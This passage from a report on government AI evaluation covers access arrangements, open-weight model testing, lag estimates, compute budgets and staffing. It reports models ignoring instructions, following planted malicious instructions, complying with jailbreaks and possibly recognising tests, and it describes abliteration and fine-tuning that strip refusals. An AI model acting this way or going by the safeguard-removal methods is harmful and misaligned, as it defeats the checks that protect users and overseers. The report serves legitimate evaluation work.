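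Closed models pose a more basic problem, because the evaluator has no copy of the weights to compare with. It can compare only one endpoint with another, so two matching endpoints might both serve something other than what the developer says. The comparison is still worth making in three cases:

- Between an account in the institute's name and one that doesn't identify it. The evaluator should use real test questions, since a developer that recognises tests might change only those answers.
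- Between the version tested before release and the one on sale, using answers saved from the earlier test.
- Between an enclave and the public API. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but the developer could still load different weights from those it uses for customers.

Each comparison needs the same filters and settings on both sides. A research account with its filters off will differ from an ordinary account for legitimate reasons, so the evaluator should compare the two with harmless prompts.

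### How independent each form is

An ordinary account gives the developer the least influence over the model tested and the published findings. Remote inspection best keeps the evaluator's questions confidential, but it can't begin until the developer agrees. A research account often allows deeper study than an ordinary account, but it requires evaluators to tell the developer who they are and what concerns them.

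| Question | Ordinary account | Research account | Remote inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the model and version? | The evaluator, from what is on sale, though it can't be sure which model answers | The developer, though the evaluator can make requests | The developer, which loads the weights |
| Who set the questions and methods? | The evaluator, within the API's functions and the terms of service | The evaluator, within the agreed scope | The evaluator, but the developer must approve the code |
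| Who could watch, limit or stop the tests? | The developer or cloud host, even without knowing who the tester is | The developer, which knows who the tester is | The developer can refuse a test, and whoever launched the enclave can switch it off. Neither can read the questions if the protection works |
| Who could change or block publication? | Nobody at the company, unless the terms restrict publication | Possibly the developer, depending on the agreement | Depends on the agreement. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no score became public |
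| Can someone else repeat the work? | Yes, while the version stays on sale and if the evaluator shares its questions | Only someone to whom the developer gives the same access | Only if the developer loads the same weights again |

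## Testing open-weight models on the state's own machines

A state evaluator that downloads an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer. The developer can't read the evaluator's questions, tighten a filter or close its account. But the evaluator can't study the most capable models this way, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. It also has to work out how to get the model's best performance without the developer's help.

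### From download to publication

The evaluator first downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face, and should check that the licence allows testing and modification. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters and uses the permissive MIT licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The evaluator then computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the one on the download page. It should keep its own copy of the weights, because the developer can take the page down.

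To *host the model*, the evaluator chooses how much to compress it and loads it onto a server with enough AI chips to hold it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran an 8-bit version instead of the full 16-bit one because Z.ai itself seemed to serve the 8-bit version to users. The servers can be outside government buildings. CAISI used cloud servers, which keep the developer out but require some trust in the cloud company.

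Next, the evaluator *reproduces a published score* to check its set-up. CAISI reran a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics competition on GLM-5.2 and matched Z.ai's results. A mismatch could have meant a software error, a wrong setting or damage from compression. To reproduce a score, the evaluator has to use the developer's settings. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says to leave the model's reasoning effort at the maximum when reproducing its benchmark scores.

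This check can still miss serious errors, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and awards up to 16 points for how much control the model's attack gains. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, against 2.80 for its predecessor. The logs showed that it had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A test of single questions and answers would probably have missed this problem because it arose over many rounds of tool use. Evaluators should therefore also reproduce a score from a long task with tools.

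The next step is *elicitation*, or getting a model to show what it can do. CAISI tested mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The token allowance, which limits how much text a model may process, can matter far more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured cyber ability by the length of task a model could handle, in hours of human work. When the researchers raised the allowance from two million to ten million tokens, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

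To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the evaluator should also modify it. It can fine-tune the model or "abliterate" it, which means editing the weights to remove the tendency to refuse. The earlier tampering studies showed that fine-tuning recovered abilities that prompts missed. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, so it did not use one of the main advantages of holding the weights. It acknowledged that its safeguard results were therefore only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

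The evaluator then *compares the model with others*, because a score of 21% on ExploitBench means little by itself. CAISI gave the same tasks to OpenAI and Anthropic models through APIs with the developers' system-level filters turned off, which required those companies' cooperation. An evaluator without such access would have to use the public versions.

The evaluator should publish the hashes, compression level, settings, prompts, token limits and number of attempts with its results, so that another institute can repeat the test.

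### What no API allows

Anyone with the weights can repeat the work on exactly the same model, even years later. They may not get the same text, since models usually generate text partly at random and different chips round numbers differently. But if the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the set-up, because the model hasn't changed.

An evaluator can also run new tests on old models. If researchers discover a new attack in 2028, an evaluator could try it on every open-weight model released since 2025 to find out when the weakness first appeared. By then, developers may have retired most of the closed models from that period.

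An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its test questions secret, and only the hardware limits usage. It can run the 30,000 queries needed to study rare behaviour, read the model's internal states for each one, and fine-tune the model towards any goal. Attackers can do the same, so testing a modified open-weight model measures a real risk. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the institute's Model Transparency team does research that requires weights.

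A developer's own service may run different weights from the ones it released, or add filters, so a government that wants to know how safe Z.ai's chatbot is for its citizens has to test the chatbot itself.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published most of its work on open-weight models as evaluations of Chinese developers.

| Model | Published | Design | Who ran the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
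| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, four American models for comparison | Probably CAISI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 8 capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | 9 benchmarks in five fields | CAISI, on cloud servers |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus tests of security and safeguards | CAISI, on cloud servers |
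| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | 41 exploit tasks and a simulated network, jointly with UK AISI | Almost certainly a hosted service |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The announcement does not state who hosted the models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report states that CAISI downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them itself, so it probably did the same in 2025.

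Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, though the results varied by test. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, it scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7%. On Cybench, another cybersecurity test, both scored 40%, far behind GPT-5's 73.5%. When the model was asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

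DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to CAISI (2026), while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The results differed mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but scored 44% on PortBench, a secret software test that CAISI built, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber tasks. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber questions but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. This sensitivity to wording may explain why the nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier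 on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, and none of its biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses.

Kimi K3 became available on 16 July, but Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment on 23 July. They did not name the host, but said the hosting set-up had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 also attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while two closed models had done so six and seven times.

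CAISI added an assessment of *GLM-5.3* on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights became public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, quotes CAISI as ranking the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### How to measure a lag in months

The simplest way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is to find an older closed model with a similar score and count the months between their release dates. UK AISI did this for cyber ability. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and also tested models on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but on the networks it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months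 earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind closed models on the short tasks.

UK AISI used these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. But V4-Pro's lag was longer than seven months on one network, The Last Ones. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out.

CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

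p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. This puts models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests. CAISI converts θ into points, and a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

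CAISI expresses this in months by finding the date when American models reached the same level. It also draws a straight trend line through the leading models of each country. A trend line can give a different lag from a direct match. Suppose the leading closed models score 800 points in January, 900 in April and 1,300 in July, and an open-weight model released in July scores 900. It matches the April model, so its lag is three months. But the best-fitting line through the three closed models reaches 900 in late February, which makes the lag just over four months.

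CAISI's figure of eight months is compatible with UK AISI's four to seven because the two bodies measure different things. CAISI's figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields, including mathematics and science, while UK AISI tested only cyber ability. CAISI also compares Chinese models with US ones, while UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. On cyber tasks, both bodies matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. Across all fields, CAISI matched it to a model two months older.

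Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and Lyptus Research found a gap of 5.7 months for open models in general. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data showing a gap of four to eight months in overall performance.

All these lags are measured from the closed model's public release. Its developer had the model earlier, so open-weight models are further behind what companies use internally than the published figures suggest.

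### Which findings carry over to closed models

Findings about methods carry over best to closed models. For example, Japan's institute found that a few software settings could hide most of a model's ability, which is relevant to any test of an agent. An evaluator can also practise fine-tuning on an open-weight model before getting brief access to a closed one. But it has to recheck methods that read a model's internal states, because a closed model may have a different structure. A method that works on an open-weight model may also fail on a more capable model that is better at recognising tests.

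Findings about what models can do at a given capability level carry over roughly to closed models. If GLM-5.2 can complete a certain attack, closed models with similar scores can probably do so too, and stronger ones almost certainly can. But item response theory reduces each model to one number, and models have uneven strengths. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind it on a simulated network. The evaluator should use the open-weight model to decide which dangers to look for, then confirm them on the closed one.

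Findings about one company's safeguards hardly carry over to another's. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but there is no reason to expect similar results from companies that train their models differently and run different filters. Findings about a model's behaviour hardly carry over either. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but a model from OpenAI might not.

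### What an evaluator would learn too late

An evaluator limited to open-weight models has to wait for a comparable model to appear and then test it. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and NIST (2026) published the result nine days later.

| Ability | First seen in a closed model | Comparable open-weight model | State report on that model | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability of GPT-5 | August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | May 2026 | About 9 months |
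| Cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | July 2026 | About 5 months |
| Exploit writing of Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | September 2026 | About 5 months |

The comparison with Mythos Preview is approximate and applies to ExploitBench, where CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview and Japan's institute measured 52% for GLM-5.3. The delay matters most for a sudden jump like this one. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and knew about the jump in April. An institute without access to closed models would have had its own evidence only in September, when anyone could already download a model with similar ability. It could still have helped defenders decide what to repair, but it couldn't have warned them in advance.

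Developers can also stop publishing weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer could cancel a release for the same reason. If all developers stopped publishing weights today, an evaluator now six months behind the frontier would be 18 months behind in a year. The models it already had would still be useful for research on methods, but less and less useful for studying current dangers. Pressure to stop will probably grow as open-weight models become more dangerous, which is also when evaluators most need to study them.

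### Did CAISI's reports serve a political purpose?

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. When the first report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as evidence that "American AI dominates". Since the centre was renamed in June 2025, every assessment of a named model in NIST's list of CAISI publications has been of a Chinese one.

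The commission affected which questions CAISI asked. CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but NIST's announcement mentions no such test for American political claims. The safeguard comparison in the GLM-5.2 report also favors American companies, because their models ran with the filters that protect their public services, while GLM-5.2 ran without any extra filters. This fairly represents what happens when people host GLM-5.2 themselves, but it may overstate the gap between the American companies' services and the one run by GLM-5.2's developer.

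Several features of the capability tests make it harder to dismiss the results as propaganda. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their scores, which rules out many ways of making a model look weak by running it badly. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop tests that the model did well on. Outsiders can't check PortBench because it is secret, but V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5, 46% to 79%, on a non-public reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation.

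CAISI has also published results that didn't suit the government. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one.

The best evidence comes from other countries' institutes. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, and Japan's institute got 21.0% after correcting its settings. The joint British and American report gave 24% for the same model without explaining the difference, so a difference of a few points shouldn't be given much weight. For GLM-5.3, 日本時事新聞 lists three scores out of 16: 8.34 from Japan's institute, about 8.70 from Z.ai and about 9.8 from CAISI. CAISI's score is probably higher because it took the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan's institute made one. A model that solves a task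 40% of the time has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts.

These comparisons support CAISI's findings on cyber ability, including its findings that a Chinese model had progressed rapidly. They don't test its findings on censorship or cost.

### How independent the findings are

1. *Who chose the model and version?* The evaluator, from the models that developers have published. The developer decides what to release and when, but can't alter a downloaded copy.
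2. *Who set the questions and methods?* The evaluator. Its skill, hardware and the licence set the limits. In CAISI's case, the government also chose the subject.
3. *Who could watch, limit or stop the tests?* Nobody at the developer. A cloud company could interrupt tests on rented servers, and closed models used for comparison still depend on their own developers.
4. *Who could change or block publication?* Only the evaluator's own government.
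5. *Can someone else repeat the work?* Yes, with the same weights, enough computing power and a full account of the set-up. Secret questions have to pass between institutes in confidence. Comparisons with closed models are repeatable only while those versions remain available.

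## Estimating and obtaining compute

An evaluator that downloads a model also needs compute, meaning AI chips and time on them. It has to estimate how much memory it needs to host the model, how much more it needs for fine-tuning, and how many tokens its tests will use. An evaluator that uses an API doesn't have to host the model, but it pays for every token.

### Memory for hosting a model

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The basic formula is:

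memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. At 16 bits, each takes up two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB of memory. Compressing the parameters to 8 bits reduces this to 1,000 GB, and compressing them to 4 bits reduces it to 500 GB. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB in total, so it can easily hold the 4-bit version and barely hold the 8-bit version, but it can't hold the 16-bit version.

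Published figures for real models agree with the formula. Large 3, from the French company Mistral, has 675 billion parameters, so its weights take up 675 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 1,350 GB at 16. Mistral AI's *mistralai/Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* confirms that the 8-bit version runs on one eight-chip H200 server, and Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* notes that the 16-bit version needs several servers. Stanciuc's (2026) *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* reports that a compressed version of Large 3's trillion-parameter successor runs on four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips.

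The formula underestimates the memory needed for Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* explains that the developer trained it to work with 4-bit weights, so the formula gives 1,390 GB. The chipmaker AMD (2026) found that the files take up 1,561 GB, because parts of the model stay at 16 bits and the 4-bit numbers need scaling factors. When AMD loaded K3 onto a server with eight of its MI355X chips, the total rose to about 1,640 GB, 18% more than the formula gives, because AMD's software copies some parts of the model to every chip.

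The server also needs memory for the context, the text that the model is working on. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, so a longer context takes more memory. For K3, a single context of a million tokens adds about 15 GB per chip. AMD's server would have room for roughly five more contexts of that length, before other overheads. An evaluator that wants to run 50 long attempts at once would need more servers. K3 saves memory by storing results for each token in only 24 of its 93 layers, and many other models need more memory for the same context.

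A model that fits on a server may still run too slowly for large tests. AMD checked its set-up with 1,319 school mathematics questions and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, but published no speeds. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, according to the cloud company Northflank.

Heavy compression can also distort results. The vLLM software project's *Mistral Large 3* reports that the 4-bit version performed about as well as the 8-bit one on short contexts but got worse above 64,000 tokens. Long agent tests can easily exceed that length. An evaluator that uses a 4-bit version to save money should repeat some of its longest tasks at 8 bits, unless the developer trained the model for 4 bits.

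### The cost of running tests

The cost of a test through an API is:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of 200 tasks, using 2 million tokens per run. That comes to 4 billion tokens, or $20,000 at $5 per million. If each run uses 20 million tokens, the cost rises to $200,000.

The price per token is hard to predict because input, output and repeated input usually have different prices. Most of the tokens agents use are input, because they resend the whole history of their work to the model at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction finance, about 97% of the tokens were input. One round used 10.2 million tokens, which at list prices would have cost $57 with Claude Opus 4.8 (about $5.60 per million) but less than $3 with any of the open-weight models tested. Stronger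 open-weight models save less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best one at 60% of the leading closed model's price.

Actual bills can be much lower than list prices suggest. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, UK AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens each. The runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, whereas 50 million tokens at $5 per million would cost $250. Many runs probably ended early, and developers often charge less for repeated input. An evaluator should therefore run a small sample of its tasks first and base its budget on the bill.

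*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen, even though the price of a given level of performance had fallen steeply. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), testing one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a benchmark that cost more than $2,200 for one pass with the most expensive model. Both figures are for a single agent, so the total grows with each additional model and repeated run.

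An evaluator that hosts the model itself pays for servers by the hour. If a server costs $40 an hour and processes 10,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output, the 4 billion tokens would take 111 hours and cost about $4,400. Ten times as many tokens would take 46 days and cost about $44,000, so an evaluator with less time would have to rent more servers.

### Why scores rise with the token budget

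The number of tokens per attempt affects the result as well as the cost. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length, in human working time, of cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

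In the study with Irregular, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token limit doubled. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 2 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points per doubling, it will solve about 57% with 20 million. Each further 5-point gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. On two simulated networks, UK AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

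The effect varies by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at UK AISI, gave six models much larger budgets than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*:

| Benchmark | Usual tokens per attempt | Tokens allowed in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
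| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small mostly because the usual budgets were already large. Software scores rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, had levelled off within the usual small budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gains varied widely between models.

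The test conditions also favored the models. A model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any of them was right. In half the runs, it also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for cyber-attacks, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but less realistic for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

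UK AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It also understates progress, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. Over the past year, the upward trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

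### Testing on a small budget

A poorly funded evaluator will tend to underestimate what models can do, which makes them look safer. A criminal can put far more effort into a single target than an evaluator can put into each of its tasks. At $5 per million tokens, using 50 million tokens on one target would cost the criminal $250. An evaluator that allowed 50 million tokens for each of 2,000 attempts would pay up to $500,000.

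A small budget can also lead evaluators to rank models in the wrong order. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) tested 12 agents on computer science research tasks and found that the leading agent changed with the budget per run. An evaluator with little money might therefore concentrate on the wrong model.

The best remedy is to spend more on the tasks the model doesn't solve at first. With $20,000, the evaluator in the example could start with two attempts at each of the 200 tasks, limited to 2 million tokens per attempt, for $4,000. If 80 tasks remain unsolved, the other $16,000 pays for two more attempts at each, with a limit of 20 million tokens per attempt. This gives a much better idea of what the model can do at its best, but two attempts are too few to measure how reliably it succeeds.

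Irregular suggests choosing the token limit by *cost per success*, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is so low that almost no attempts succeed, and also when it is so high that the evaluator pays for runs to continue long after they have gone wrong. The cheapest limit, somewhere in between, is sensible for routine tests, but an evaluator looking for the most a model can do has to go beyond it.

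Researchers are also trying to make tests shorter. *EarlyEval* tries to predict from the start of a run whether it will succeed, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* looks for smaller sets of tasks that give similar results. Both approaches are promising for comparing ordinary models but riskier for detecting new dangers, because a new model may succeed late in a run or on tasks the evaluator left out.

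An evaluator should publish its token limit and show how the score changed with token use up to that limit. UK AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, because without it models succeed too often for AISI to measure how long a task they can handle. It also runs models with larger budgets to find out what they can do.

Evaluators also need to explain how they count. UK AISI counts all tokens equally, while CAISI uses a weighted total for some tests:

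weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

For example, CAISI would count a run with 300,000 output tokens, 1 million unique input tokens and 20 million total input tokens as 930,000 weighted tokens, which is within its limit of 1 million for two benchmarks. UK AISI would count the same run as more than 20 million tokens. CAISI set a limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, and acknowledges that token budgets are probably one reason its scores there tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

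### Memory for modifying a model

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, needs far more memory than hosting. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy
- 8 bytes for two running averages that steady the training

A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16,000 GB, or 15 of the H200 servers, plus memory for intermediate results. Kimi K3 would need about 44,000 GB, or 40 servers.

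Evaluators can avoid most of this by freezing the original model and training a small added part. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model consists largely of big grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each grid unchanged and trains two thin strips of numbers, which multiply together to form a correction to the grid. A grid of 7,168 by 7,168 has 51 million numbers. Two strips, each 16 numbers wide, together have 229,000, less than 0.5% as many.

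Suppose the added part has 5 billion parameters and the frozen model has a trillion. At 16 bytes each, the added parameters take up 80 GB. The frozen model needs another 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which leaves too little room on one H200 server for intermediate results, so the evaluator should plan for two. At 4 bits, the total is 580 GB, and one server may be enough. However, Mistral AI recommends the 8-bit version for fine-tuning Large 3 because it can be more precise.

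LoRA is a good first choice for recovering abilities that a model refuses to use or that its developer has suppressed. Che and colleagues did this on a small model in a few training steps, so the training can be short. But if LoRA fails, full fine-tuning might succeed, so the evaluator should say in its report which method it used. At $40 an hour per server, 15 servers cost $14,400 a day. A state evaluator can afford that occasionally, but it also needs fast links between the servers and staff who know how to train across them.

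### Where to get compute

| Source | Capacity or cost | Waiting time | Security | Dependence on AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National research computer | Thousands of chips, shared with other users | Often long, unless the evaluator has a reserved share | Depends on the site, and many outsiders use the machine | Low |
| Commercial cloud | As much as the evaluator can pay for | Often short for one server, longer for many linked ones | Good, but the evaluator has to trust the cloud company | High if the company builds or invests in models |
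| The evaluator's own secure cluster | Whatever the state buys | Months or more for purchase and installation | Best, if the state runs it well | Low, apart from the chipmaker |
| Credits from a developer | Whatever the developer offers | Short once the developer agrees | The developer can usually see the tests | Complete |

Britain has gone furthest in reserving public machines for its evaluator. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised UK AISI a dedicated share of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. UK AISI decides how to use its share, but the roadmap doesn't include its size. The government plans to expand the resource from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030 (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second).

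Without a reserved share, UK AISI would have to compete with many other users. DSIT described Britain's public research computers as "routinely oversubscribed" and said its process for allocating them had often been slow. Demand has since grown. According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), start-ups applied for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that a successful company can receive up to a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, enough to run 14 eight-chip servers for a year.

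The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and Europe's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, give researchers access to large machines. They suit planned research, such as developing fine-tuning methods, better than urgent tests of new models. NAIRR relies partly on contributions from technology companies, including some that build frontier models, so evaluators should check who provides the machines they use.

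The commercial cloud is better for urgent work. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest cloud companies, all build their own models and have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI. An evaluator that tests a model from one of these companies, or from its competitor, should rent from a company with no stake in either.

A dedicated cluster costs more at the start. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, the 15 needed to fully fine-tune a trillion-parameter model would cost $6 million, before electricity and staff. The state would also have to replace the chips every few years. A dedicated cluster makes sense only for work too sensitive for a shared machine, and one or two servers are enough for much of that work.

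Free API credits from a developer can save an evaluator hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they let the developer decide how thoroughly the evaluator can test its model. A state evaluator should accept them only to supplement tests it could fund on its own.

### What the three public bodies have

DSIT (2026) budgeted £60 million for UK AISI's research and development in 2026–27, 13% less than the year before. The cut came just as UK AISI's own research showed that evaluations need more tokens. The budget covers much besides computing, which the government doesn't list separately. The reserved share of the AI Research Resource comes on top of this budget and may be worth a great deal.

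One $200,000 test uses 2% of CAISI's $10 million annual budget, so the centre could not run many large tests a year through commercial APIs at full price. It therefore depends more on developers for free access, and open-weight models become more attractive because it can run them cheaply.

The AI Office's spending on computing is unclear. It can avoid some of the cost by using an access decision to test models on developers' own servers. But to work on a copy of the weights, the office would need its own machines or a share of EuroHPC's.

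### What remains out of reach

No state evaluator can train a frontier model for comparison. Training two models that differ only in a particular set of data or a training method could show whether that difference causes a dangerous behaviour. Suppose one such model takes 10^27 calculations to train, and a supercomputer achieves 30% of its theoretical speed. Britain's AI Research Resource would need about five years to train it using all 21 of its exaFLOPS. With 420 exaFLOPS it would need three months, but by the time it has that much, frontier models will probably need far more. DSIT expects demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

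Public spending won't close the gap between public and private computing capacity. Britain plans to invest up to £2 billion in public computing by 2030, while the largest cloud companies committed more than $300 billion to new infrastructure in 2025 alone. Evaluators can experiment on small models instead, but the results may not hold for large ones.

Testing models thoroughly on very long tasks is also too expensive. If a task that takes a person a week uses a billion tokens, one attempt costs $5,000 at $5 per million tokens. Ten attempts at each of 200 such tasks would cost $10 million, which is CAISI's entire annual budget. An evaluator can afford a few attempts, which may be enough to show that a model can do the work but not enough to rule it out.

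## Hiring and keeping qualified staff

A state evaluator needs staff in at least six roles. A team that lacks one of them can still produce a score, but the score may be wrong, or the evaluator may be unable to use it.

| Role | What goes wrong without it | Can the evaluator share or contract it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation researchers | Scores come out too low, and the model looks safer than it is | Keep a core team. Outsiders can make a second attempt |
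| Engineers | Software bugs look like weaknesses in the model, and set-up takes up the time for testing | Keep a core team. Institutes can share software |
| Statisticians | Too few runs, no comparison group, or chance differences reported as findings | Yes, if they join before the test begins |
| Specialists in cyber, biology and chemistry | Tests measure textbook knowledge instead of the steps that stop real attackers | Yes, from defence laboratories, other agencies or companies |
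| Security staff | Secret questions leak, and developers have good reason to refuse access | Partly, from the parent department or an intelligence agency |
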